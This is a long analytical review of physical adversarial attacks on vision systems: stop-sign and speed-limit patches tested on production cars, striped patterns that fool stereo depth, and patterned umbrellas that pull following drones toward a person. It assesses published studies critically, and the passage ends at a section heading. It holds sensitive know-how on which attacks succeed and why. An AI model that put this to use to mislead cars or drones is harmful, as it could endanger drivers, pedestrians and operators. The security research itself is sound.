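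Kazoom and colleagues dismiss white-box assumptions as unrealistic because attackers rarely know everything about a deployed system. This fairly describes a closed cloud service, whose model never leaves the provider's computers, but it fits other products less well.

Many developers start from a model that anyone can download. If they use it unchanged, the attacker can download the same parameters. Training it further on their own pictures changes the parameters, but the public version is still closely related and probably a good surrogate. For example, Han and colleagues' attacks on web agents worked far better on models closely related to the surrogate than on other model families. The attacker still has to find out which public model a product uses, and companies seldom publicize this.

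Attackers can also buy a device and examine it. Wyze, which makes inexpensive home cameras, publishes their firmware (the software built into them) on its website, according to *AI'll Be Watching You* by the security company HiddenLayer. HiddenLayer's researchers explored the files on one of these cameras with the help of tools that hobbyists had already released. If a model runs on the device, this access may expose its parameters, unless the maker has encrypted them. The owner can also test patterns at home for as long as they like without anyone noticing.

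People have studied street cameras even though they can't simply buy one. In September 2026, 404 Media and WIRED reported that a group of hackers had taken down a roadside camera made by Flock Safety and copied nearly everything stored on it. Flock's cameras photograph passing vehicles so that police can search for them by number plate. The group told 404 Media that it preferred studying the cameras to destroying them (Cox, 2026, *Hackers Stole Flock’s Camera Software*). The security researcher Jon Gaines had already reverse engineered a Flock reader in 2025 and documented flaws in it (Constantin, 2026, *Why just destroy them*).

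The hackers obtained working software as well as recordings. Constantin reports that the camera ran about 20 apps built by Flock. Cox reports that its software detected people, vehicles, number plates and bicycles. TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) adds that the clips lasted one or two seconds and that about 21 days of logs recorded roughly 1.6 million images of 50,200 vehicles.

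Much of the camera's most sensitive storage stayed encrypted, and the hackers didn't break into Flock's servers. That makes the copy less useful to someone designing a patch, because the servers appeared to read plates and identify a vehicle's make or colour. The camera only found the objects and chose which pictures to upload.

It is unclear whether the copy included usable model parameters, and TechSpot mentions none. Investigators who tested the clips detected people in 11 of them, all on motorcycles, but they could have used either the camera's own detector or other software. The incident therefore shows that outsiders can get software and data from a street camera, but it does not show that they can carry out a white-box attack on one.

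Even without parameters, the copy would help with several of the other kinds of access. The clips show how vehicles look from the camera's position, including their size and the image compression, so a surrogate trained on them would be much closer to the target than one trained on web photographs. They also show some of the detector's natural mistakes. It sometimes identified bumper stickers as number plates, and once did the same with a flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag. An attacker who wanted to create false plate detections could start from these mistakes without calculating a gradient.

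Flock also accidentally exposed instructions for the overseas workers who label its training footage, as 404 Media reported in *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build Its Surveillance AI*. An attacker can learn from such instructions which categories a model is trained on, but not its weights.

Removing a camera is illegal, as Flock pointed out in its response, and police around the United States have arrested several people accused of tampering with them. Anyone who can take down a camera has already stopped it from recording, so copying its model is useful only for attacking other cameras. Flock operates in thousands of communities, and whatever one person learns from a single unit may apply to every camera with the same software. The hackers say they are publishing details so that others can follow them. Flock can respond with a software update, which might stop a patch tuned to the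 old model from working.

White-box access is a reasonable assumption when a skilled attacker can own the target device or identify the public model that the target product is built on. For most street cameras and cloud services, it is a worst-case assumption, though outsiders can often learn enough to build a better surrogate model.

### Stripes and stereo depth

Some patterns cause errors without any of this preparation. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, September 2026) describes tests by Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, on systems that estimate distance with a pair of cameras. Plain repeated patterns, such as black and white stripes, made these systems judge objects to be nearer or farther than they were.

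The weakness comes from how stereo vision works. The two cameras see an object from slightly different positions, so it appears at a slightly different place in each picture. Software finds the matching points and calculates the distance as

$$Z = \frac{f\,B}{d}$$

where $B$ is the gap between the cameras, $f$ their focal length in pixels and $d$ the shift between the two pictures in pixels. Take cameras 12 cm apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A fence 10 m away shifts by 12 pixels. If its slats repeat every 4 pixels, each slat in one picture also matches its neighbours in the other, at shifts of 8 and 16 pixels. Software that picks one of those will place the fence at 15 m or 7.5 m.

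Rampazzi's team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of it to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The pattern didn't have to cover the whole scene.

An attacker would need to know very little about the model to cause some error of this kind, since real fences can cause one by accident. The attacker would mainly need to know that the product uses stereo cameras. Producing a particular error at a particular moment would take more knowledge, because the formula depends on the gap between the cameras, their focal length and the object's distance. An attacker could measure most of these on a car or robot of the same type, and none requires knowing the network's parameters.

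An attacker doesn't have to compute striped patterns against a model, so they are not adversarial patches in the strict sense. They don't change the labels that a classifier or detector gives, and a product that measures distance in another way, such as with lidar, doesn't share the weakness. The errors in different systems have the same cause, so developers can address it directly. The Florida team changed a conventional algorithm to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a false match, and modified AI models to respond differently to those patterns.

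## Fooling a sign detector versus changing what a car does

The success rates given so far for road signs mostly measure how often a model got a sign wrong in a single frame. A car reacts to a long series of frames and combines them with other information, so a patch can fool the sign detector most of the time without changing where the car stops.

### The steps between a frame and the brakes

A patch might make the detector miss a stop sign in one frame. At 20 frames a second, the detector can still find the sign in the next frame, 0.05 seconds later, when the car is slightly closer.

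A tracker then links the detections from frame to frame. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes trackers that accept an object only after several detections in a row and drop it only after several misses in a row. Baidu's Apollo driving software requires four detections and six misses. One research tracker waits for 40 misses, or two seconds at 20 frames a second. With such settings, an appearing attack needs a few detections in a row, while a hiding attack has to prevent such a run or cause enough misses in a row for the tracker to drop the object.

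Some cars also store the position of a detected sign until they have passed it. If a car's map includes a stop sign, the car can stop there even if it doesn't detect the sign. The car could also ignore any sign that isn't on the map, but it would then miss temporary signs at roadworks.

Autonomous vehicles increasingly combine cameras with lidar and radar (Khan, Islam and Hasan, *SoK*, 2026), whose readings may contradict the camera's. These sensors can detect that something is standing by the road, but they can't read an ordinary printed sign. They should therefore help more against a patch that hides a pedestrian than against one that hides the meaning of a sign.

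Planning software uses all this to choose a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. Timing matters here. At speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, the shortest distance in which a car can stop is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car braking hard, at 6 m/s², needs about 10 m to stop from 25 mph, 15 m from 30 mph and 20 m from 35 mph. To make a car run a stop sign, a hiding attack has to keep the car from registering the sign until the car is closer than its stopping distance. In a car that only assists its driver, the driver can still brake.

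### Early tests on Teslas

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes several of these steps inside a Model S. The researchers had full access to the car's driving computer. One large neural network handled most of the vision processing. Other programs filtered its results, tracked lanes and objects, and built a map of the surroundings for the controller.

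The researchers could make the car miss a real lane line only by using patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. But a few small stickers on the road at a junction were enough to create a false lane line, which the car, steering itself, followed into the oncoming lane. They attributed this to the lack of a cross-check, since the car steered using only the camera's lane recognition.

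Researchers at Tencent Keen Security Lab also turned on the car's automatic wipers by showing a computed image on a television. In comments the lab published, Tesla replied that drivers would not encounter a television directly in front of the windscreen. Tesla said of the lane test that a driver could easily take over at any time and should always be ready to.

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a test on two 2016 Teslas with an older Mobileye camera system. Stickers computed to fool the researchers' own classifier also fooled the cars. The researchers then reduced the stickers to a single strip of black tape, about 5 cm long, on a 35 mph sign, and the car displayed a limit of 85 mph. When the driver engaged cruise control in a particular way, the car began to accelerate towards that speed, and the driver braked long before it got there.

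This was a system-level success, but it depended on an old camera, one version of one feature and an action by the driver, and in the end it didn't need a computed pattern. A 2020 car with Mobileye's newer camera was not fooled in a brief test, and McAfee called the work "highly academic at this time". According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Mobileye responded that autonomous vehicles would supplement sensing with other data, such as crowdsourced maps. No such check stopped the 2016 cars from using the false limit.

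### Why simulated cars kept stopping

Neither company measured how often published stop-sign patches would make a car run the sign. Wang and colleagues, at the University of California, Irvine, measured this in simulation. They printed full-size stop signs carrying patches from three published attacks and filmed them along a real road from 45 m to 4 m away. For each stretch of the approach, they measured how often a detector found the sign. They then simulated a car approaching at 25, 30 or 35 mph, whose detector missed the sign at the measured rates. The rest of the car's software included a standard tracker and Apollo's planner.

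The attacks succeeded in about 45% of frames on average, and the best one in 71.2%. But at speeds where the car reliably stopped for an ordinary stop sign, it never ran a patched one. The tracker was always tracking the sign by the time the car came within braking distance.

The measurements behind the 71.2% show how little a frame-level average can mean. They come from tests on YOLOv2.

| Distance to the sign | Detected, no patch | Detected, with patch |
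|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

Beyond 20 m, YOLOv2 didn't detect the unaltered sign either, but the average counts nearly every miss at that range as a success for the attacker. An unaltered sign scored the same way would "succeed" about 66% of the time. The patch had most of its effect in the last 5 m, where a car travelling at 25 mph can no longer stop.

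Wang and colleagues then designed SysAdv, which concentrates on the part of the approach that determines whether the car stops, from where the detector first picks up the sign to the braking distance. It also accounts for the fact that, at constant speed, a sign looks small for most of the approach and large only briefly. Earlier attacks had given all sizes equal weight. The next table shows how often the car ran the sign with the original patches and with the redesigned ones, in ten runs each. A dash marks speeds the researchers left out because the car didn't stop reliably even for an ordinary sign.

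| Original attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 0% → 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 0% → 10% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |

The average increase is about 70 percentage points. The attack works better at higher speeds because a faster car needs more room to stop, so the patch only has to work while the sign is still distant and small. Gentler braking has the same effect. When the researchers lowered the car's deceleration to 3.4 m/s², even an original patch made it fail to stop at the sign at 35 mph in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another.

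The earlier attacks failed completely only against stop signs. With a published T-shirt pattern meant to hide pedestrians, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned pattern raised this to 82%. But the simulated car relied on its camera, and lidar or radar could have detected the pedestrian.

These results show that tracking and planning don't reliably protect a car from an attacker who knows the detector and designs the attack for the car's whole approach to the sign. The simulation may have made the attack harder than it would be on a real road, because it dropped detections at random within each stretch. Real errors tend to cluster, which leaves longer gaps for the tracker to bridge. But the simulated car also had no long-term memory for signs, which may have made the attack easier.

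Many tests still use distances that matter little for a moving car. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, all the photographs of a patched speed-limit sign were taken from 0.76 m to 4.58 m away. A car at 25 mph covers that stretch in about a third of a second, after the sign has already been in view for some time.

### Four production cars

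The most informative test is in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a study from the same laboratory that used cars anyone can buy. The researchers borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and say only that the four are among these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

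Wang and colleagues tested three published hiding attacks. RP2 is the method Eykholt's group used on detectors in 2018, and SIB is an attack from 2019. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia and Lu, 2022) describes the third, FTE, which had fooled a sign-recognition system based on YOLOv5 and, in one test, an unnamed commercial car. None of the three teams had released their code, so Wang's group rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. On the original test set-ups, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE performed about as well as the published versions, and SIB did better.

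Each attack was computed on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Car C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed-limit signs, and C2 both, which gives five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two surrogates for each pairing, there were 30 combinations.

On a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, the researchers drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph from about 50 m away, three times for each combination. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. They used the later point for speed limits because all three cars that read them wait until then to display the new limit. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

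Two of the 30 combinations, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The other 28 failed in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

The transfer rates published in the original papers were also a poor guide to which attack would work. RP2 had the lowest rate of the three, 18.9%, but was one of the two that hid the stop sign from C2. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, but failed on all four cars.

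With only three runs per combination, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. More runs would have taken most of a day for each car, and the light would have changed. But the attacks failed in 84 of 90 runs, so there is little doubt that they seldom work on these cars under these conditions.

The results may apply to fewer cars than the researchers suggest. They estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by all five possible brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

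### Signs that stay in memory

Looking for an explanation, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars kept signs in memory after they were out of view. The researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. When they drove each car past the spot, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as though the sign were still there, but C1 never did.

The researchers call this spatial memorization. Once the system has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has passed that position, however long that takes. A tracker typically drops an object within three seconds of its last detection.

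Memory makes a hiding attack harder because one successful detection anywhere on the approach is enough to defeat it. For the same reason, an appearing attack becomes easier, since it only has to work once. Suppose the car gets $m$ separate chances to detect the sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability $p$. If the chances are independent, then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^m, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - (1-p)^m$$

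With ten chances, the two kinds of attack fare very differently.

| Success at each chance | Hiding attack succeeds overall | Appearing attack succeeds overall |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |

If both kinds of attack fooled the detector in 50% of frames, a frame-level test would score them the same, but in a car with memory, one would almost never work and the other almost always would.

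The number of chances a detector gets to register a sign depends on the car's speed. If the detector can see the sign from distance $D$ and needs time $t$ to register it, a car travelling at speed $v$ gives it about $m = D/(vt)$ chances. If each chance takes 0.22 seconds, a sign visible from 30 m gives ten chances at 30 mph and about 60 at 5 mph. At 5 mph, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign for the whole approach only 0.2% of the time. The slow speed in the car park therefore made hiding attacks harder, and some that failed there might do better in traffic.

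Independence is a simplification, because attacks tend to have the same result in neighbouring frames. If every chance on an approach had the same outcome, a 90% attack of either kind would succeed on 90% of approaches, and memory would make no difference. Real cars fall somewhere between that extreme and full independence. The success rate also changes along the approach, and one weak stretch can make a hiding attack fail.

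Wang and colleagues accounted for such differences by multiplying the success rates measured at different distances, and averaged the results over several speeds and registration times. They rescored the three hiding attacks this way, using stop signs and publicly available detectors.

| Attack | Model known, average per frame | Model known, with memory | Transfer, average per frame | Transfer, with memory |
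|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 loses most of its success against the known model under this scoring because it hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 m and 10 m, compared with nearly all frames beyond 20 m. The scoring suits a dashboard display, which can still show a stop sign at the last moment. It is too strict on the attack if the car has to brake by itself, because detecting the sign at 8 m is too late at 30 mph.

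### Whether memory explains the low success rate

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason the attacks did so badly on the cars. The 6.67% they measured is closer to the average transfer rate with memory included (12.6%) than to the original papers' 51.6%. But the results for individual cars don't fit this explanation well.

| Car | Sign | Remembers signs? | Combinations that worked |
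|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Memory alone can't explain the low success rate of the attacks. If it were the main protection, C1 should have been the easiest car to fool, but it resisted every attack. The only car that any attack fooled remembers signs, and to fool it, a patch had to keep the stop sign from registering throughout an approach of about 20 seconds.

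The cars' detectors probably matter at least as much, since patches often fail to transfer to a model unlike the surrogate. C2's stop-sign detector may resemble the surrogates, or it may be weak. Wang and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer might tune a detector to avoid false alarms, or might still use an old design because cars take so long to develop. An attacker would find it easier to hide a real sign from a detector tuned to avoid false alarms, but harder to make it detect a sign that isn't there.

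Memory could still have affected the results on C2, C3 and C4. If a patch hid a speed-limit sign in 80% of frames, the dashboard would still show the limit, and the test would record the attack as a complete failure. The researchers couldn't see the cars' frame-by-frame results, so they couldn't distinguish a patch that worked in most frames from one that had no effect. The comparison is also weak evidence because only one car lacked memory.

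Map data can't explain the failures, because no map would include a sign set up temporarily on a car-park roof. For the same reason, the test left out the protection that map data may give some cars on public roads.

### Making a sign appear

Wang and colleagues did not test appearing attacks on the four cars, so their low success rate applies only to hiding attacks. Their calculations suggest that appearing attacks are the greater danger for cars that remember signs. SIB's hiding version looked about three times as effective as its appearing version when success was measured frame by frame and the attacker knew the model. When the calculation included the car's memory of signs, the appearing version succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding version 45.1%. The figures fell to 64.2% and 12.4% on models the attacks had not been computed for.

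Other researchers had already fooled commercial systems with false signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that computed speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition system in real driving, even though the attackers didn't know what model the system used. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021), attackers projected road signs near a car with a popular driver-assistance camera, which then gave false notifications about them. They didn't need to compute these signs against the camera's model.

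The best recent evidence comes from DiffSign, the method for disguising false signs as logos or graffiti. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports tests on two production vehicles from leading brands. The attackers didn't know either car's model. They tried to make one car display a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "Children Crossing" sign, with the pattern either straight ahead or off to the side. They drove past ten times in each arrangement, moving the car away between runs to clear its memory. The false sign appeared on the dashboard or central screen in 97% of runs.

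This is far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks, as expected from the calculation about memory. But the comparison is imperfect because the cars, signs and attack methods all differed. DiffSign also transfers unusually well between detectors. In digital tests on eight detectors, its stop-sign pattern succeeded 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for SIB.

One reason may be that DiffSign's patterns keep much of what a detector uses to recognise a sign. The researchers removed one feature at a time and found that detectors relied more on shape and colour, while people relied more on the text. A red shape without the word "STOP" can therefore fool a detector and still look odd or meaningless to a driver. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took a DiffSign pattern for a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary one. The disguise only partly worked, since 41% thought such an image was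 likely to appear in daily life.

The tests on the two production vehicles measured only what the car displayed. They didn't show that either car would slow down for a false 5 km/h limit, and a driver who saw one on a fast road would probably ignore it. The evidence for an effect on driving comes only from simulation, where a DiffSign stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three earlier kinds of pattern never did. The detector recognised one of these, SIB, only from about 15 m, too late to affect the car's decision. DiffSign worked from as far as 30 m.

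A single detection may be enough to make a dashboard display a false sign, but an attacker who wants the car to brake needs the detection to come early and needs a car that acts on signs without asking the driver. In 2020, McAfee found a car whose speed could change in response to a sign it detected, but the driver had to engage the feature first.

### Systems that drive straight from the picture

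Detecting a stop sign affects a car only if a later program acts on the detection, whereas lane lines or the whole road scene feed more directly into steering. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems steer out of their lane before a driver could react. The paper also argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware, in which the vehicle responds to an attack and its response changes the camera's next images.

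Some newer driving systems use a single end-to-end model to turn camera images into a planned path, and may have no separate sign detector or tracker to correct a mistake. *Beyond Crash* (2026) presents JackZebra, a closed-loop attack on such a model. In the physical test, the researchers programmed a small vehicle to drive straight ahead and showed it patches on a phone screen. Its steering changed depending on which patch was displayed, and it completed the attackers' whole sequence of turns in both test environments. McAfee's altered sign, by comparison, affected only a car's speed. But the JackZebra test vehicle was a research platform, and a production car may have other sensors and safety checks that could override the model.

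*Off the Rails* (2026) tests universal patches on end-to-end planners in simulation. On one driving log, the collision rate of two planners rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. The patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never made a car leave the road or drive the wrong way. For one of the planners, the rate of dangerously short times to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. The paper calls this a realistic threat, but the doubling comes from a single log, and a planner that collides in one-sixth of cases without a patch does not represent a production car well. The results are better evidence that removing the steps between image and plan can leave a research system vulnerable than that a patch would make a production car crash.

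## Attacks on machines that react: consumer drones

A drone that follows a person works in a closed loop, because its response to one frame changes what its camera sees in the next. If a pattern makes the drone fly forward by mistake, the pattern then appears larger in the picture, which can strengthen the attack. The loop can also correct the error, because the drone will back away if it recognises the person properly at the new distance.

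### How a following drone keeps its distance

The user selects a person on a screen, and the drone stores that part of the picture as a template. In each new frame, a tracker searches near the person's last position for the best match to the template and draws a box around it. The flight software steers the drone to keep the box centred. It also flies the drone forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size, which *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) calls the most widely used method of distance control.

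An object's height in the picture is proportional to its real height divided by its distance. Suppose the drone is following a person of height $H$ from a distance $d_0$, and the tracker then locks onto part of a pattern with height $h$. The drone flies forward to the distance $d$ at which the box is as tall as it was before:

$$\frac{h}{d} = \frac{H}{d_0}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{h}{H}\, d_0$$

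When the tracker's box around a person shrinks, it is normally because the person is walking away, so the drone follows. If the tracker mistakes an area 50 cm tall for a person 1.7 m tall, a drone 12 m away will therefore come to within 3.5 m.

Earlier attacks on trackers had other aims. In *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, Wiyatno and Xu (2019) computed posters that made a tracker lose a person walking past. They noted that a slight error in one frame isn't enough, since the tracker may keep following the person. In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) attached printed patches to a second drone and used it to lure away a small research drone meant to follow a person. The second drone could move or turn to show a different patch, so the attack could respond to the research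 drone. Both teams knew the target model's parameters.

Xie and colleagues wanted to pull the drone towards the person it is following, because if the drone just loses that person, its operator can select them again. They printed their patterns on umbrellas, which the person being followed opens and points at the drone. Their laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, also tested hiding attacks on four production cars.

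### Trials with a known tracker

Xie and colleagues computed patterns against four trackers, the transformer MixFormer and three versions of an older tracker, SiamRPN. The basic pattern makes the tracker draw a small box inside the umbrella. To make a second, "progressive" pattern, they also simulated the drone's approach so that the box would keep shrinking as the drone came closer.

The researchers built their own drone but, for safety, did not fly it in these trials. A person carried it towards the umbrella from seven starting distances between 6 m and 12 m, stopping when the box returned to its original size. The drone came within 0.5 m every time with the progressive version, which they tested on two of the trackers, and never with the basic version.

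A basic pattern holds the tracker on one fixed area, so by the formula the drone stops at a fixed fraction of its starting distance. To bring it from 12 m to 0.5 m, that area would have to be only 7 cm tall. With a progressive pattern, the tracked area keeps shrinking as the camera picks up finer detail, so the drone keeps approaching.

Every version also brought the drone within 9 m, the range of a net gun, in every trial. This is less impressive because, if the seven starting distances were evenly spaced, four were already within 9 m. Because the drone was carried rather than flown, the trials also didn't test the effects of its momentum, the wind or any safety checks in a product's flight software. The trials used the same person and location as the videos from which the patterns were computed.

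### Three commercial drones

The researchers then flew three drones that anyone can buy, without knowing what trackers they used. Each drone made ten flights.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m (capture) | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m (crash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

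The attacks succeeded at the system level, since the drones themselves flew the wrong way. A recording of the Mini's controller screen showed the tracking box shrink onto part of the umbrella while the drone descended and flew forwards. The researchers could see from this that the attack was working as intended, which was impossible in the tests on production cars.

None of the drones reacted in ten trials with a plain black umbrella. This control matters because an umbrella 1 m across is shorter than a person, so if the Mini's tracker had locked onto the whole umbrella, the drone would have come within about 7 m without any special pattern.

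However, the Mini was captured in six of just ten flights, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. It had to come only 3 m closer to count as captured. The two drones that crashed were following so closely that the pattern had to pull them in by only 1.5 m. Xie and colleagues suspect that these very light drones lack some of the Mini's checks on its tracking, and so chased the "shrunken" target at speed. The original HoverAir X1 also has no obstacle-avoidance sensors, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026), so it could not check its camera against another sensor.

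### A computed pattern or a picture of a person?

Only one umbrella design worked on the commercial drones. It was the basic pattern computed against MixFormer, and it contains a shape like a small standing person. The umbrellas computed against SiamRPN failed, although one had a very similar mix of colours.

The shape is human-like because the program was searching for a small area that the tracker would identify with high confidence as the person it was following, and a small picture of a person fits that description. If this explanation is right, an attacker might do just as well by printing a photograph.

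Xie and colleagues tested photographs of the tracked person by digitally adding them to the umbrella in their test videos. They scored each attack by how often the tracker drew a small enough box inside the umbrella with high enough confidence, averaged over a range of thresholds for size and confidence. The table shows how each computed pattern scored against the tracker it was designed for.

| Tracker | Photograph of the person | Basic pattern | Progressive pattern |
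|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 46.3% | 42.0% | 78.7% |
| SiamRPN with AlexNet | 37.2% | 17.0% | 35.6% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet | 24.9% | 44.3% | 50.8% |
| SiamRPN with MobileNet | 35.5% | 32.1% | 49.1% |
| Average | 36.0% | 33.9% | 53.6% |

The photograph beat the basic pattern on three of the four trackers. On one, it narrowly beat the progressive pattern, although the paper describes its own attack as consistently better.

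The photograph also requires no knowledge of the tracker. The human-shaped pattern averaged 18.2% on trackers it wasn't designed for, about half the photograph's score. This was still the best transfer result of any pattern. Progressive patterns averaged only 4.0%.

Photographs, however, work best when the person and place match the video. Their average score fell to 27.3% in a new location, and to 12.6% when the person was different too. Progressive patterns scored 61.8% and 34.0% in the same tests. Someone who prints their own photograph need worry less about a mismatch with the person, though a change of clothes might matter. But Xie and colleagues ran these comparisons with the progressive patterns, not the human-shaped one that fooled the products.

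A program optimised the successful umbrella's pattern using a tracker's gradients, but the pattern may work on the commercial drones mostly because it looks like a person. The flights don't show whether this is true, because the researchers compared the pattern with a black umbrella and not with a printed photograph of a person. If a photograph worked equally well, the attack would be easier to carry out, but it would be closer to a fake road sign than to an adversarial patch. Training trackers on computed patterns might then do little good, and drones would need a way to check the real size or distance of whatever they are following.

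### The survey on suspicion

Xie and colleagues also asked 200 people in the United States whether the umbrella would attract attention. After watching a video of someone holding an umbrella in a crowd on a dry day, 116 hadn't noticed the umbrella, 65 had noticed it but paid it little attention, and 19 had paid it special attention. Most respondents (158) thought it was normal to use an umbrella when it isn't raining.

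The researchers then showed their own umbrella alongside eight ordinary ones. It tied for third most eye-catching. Ten people chose it as the most suspicious, and three thought someone might use it for something illegal.

These answers make it plausible that someone could carry and open the umbrella without alarming passers-by. But asking people to pick the most suspicious of nine umbrellas doesn't measure how suspicious they would find this one on its own. The video also showed a person using an umbrella normally, whereas an attacker points it at a drone. Crouching behind the umbrella made the attack more successful, and would surely look stranger. A survey of the general public can't show how the drone's operator would react, because the operator may be watching the video feed, has a reason to be alert, and can stop the drone.

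### Why drones are a better case than road signs

The umbrella's owner can wait until the drone is close and then aim the pattern at it, whereas a sticker on a road sign has to work on any passing car, wherever it approaches from. In simulation, aiming errors of up to 10° made little difference, and the attack weakened badly only at around 30°. The attack also only has to work at short range, since consumer drones typically follow people from no more than 20 m. When the researchers filmed printed umbrellas with a phone, the umbrellas fooled known trackers at that range, and some still worked at 30 m or 40 m.

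An umbrella is also easier to carry around discreetly than patterned clothing, because it can stay folded until its owner needs it. It has to work for only a few seconds, and if it fails, the owner can try again.

The person carrying the umbrella can also benefit from the attack. Alfred Chen, the study's senior researcher, suggested in an interview that victims of stalking by drone could use the technique to protect themselves (Magill, 2026, *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own*). The university's announcement, *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones* (Bell, 2026), adds that criminals could use it against police drones and that it could hamper border patrols. The doubts about the survey hardly matter for stalking victims, who have little need to hide the attack.

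The evidence for police drones is much weaker. Xie and colleagues mention a police model whose zoom camera can read number plates from about 250 m. Even if a fixed pattern cut that distance by 70%, the drone would still be 75 m away, far beyond the reach of a net gun. Lead author Shaoyuan Xie told Bell that the use of autonomous drones in law enforcement should be reconsidered if it is so easy to seize control of them, but the team tested only three consumer drones from two manufacturers. Bell writes that the attack can work in various weather and lighting conditions, but the paper gives no separate success rates for them.

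There are also simpler methods than the patterned umbrella. Someone who only wants to stop being filmed can go indoors, and a drone hovering 2 m away is within range of a net gun and almost within reach of an ordinary umbrella. The pattern is most useful against a drone like the Mini, which follows from beyond net-gun range, and it worked against the Mini in six flights out of ten.

### Responses from manufacturers and other researchers

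The Irvine team reported the weakness to both manufacturers. According to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), DJI confirmed to Military.com that it had received the findings but declined to comment on the uses described because its products "are not intended for military purposes". Neither company seems to have announced a fix.

DroneXL argues that a simple software fix won't be enough, and suggests checking the camera against other sensors or flagging implausible movements. Checks that rely only on the tracker's output may not help much. One existing defence, which tests whether the tracker's box moves like a pedestrian's, detected 60.7% of ordinary FlyTrap attacks but only 2.8% of those redesigned to evade it. But the redesign required knowledge of the tracker, and the researchers tested it only on recorded video.

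No independent team appears to have repeated the flights. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, July 2026) cites FlyTrap but tests a different attack, which uses sound to disturb the motorised mount that steadies a drone's camera. The attack made the tracker switch to another target or lose the original one in 93.6% of simulated trials, and it succeeded in 95.5% of real tests on a commercial drone. The most reliable version requires the attacker to attach a device to the drone beforehand, which someone being followed by a stranger's drone could not do.

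## Surveillance cameras and people with a motive to evade them

Unlike someone who points a patterned umbrella at a drone, a person who walks past a street camera in a patterned shirt can't see at once whether the pattern has worked, because the camera looks the same whether or not its software has detected them. But the motive is clearer than for altering road signs, since many people don't want cameras to track them. A printed shirt is also legal almost everywhere.

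### The first patches people wore

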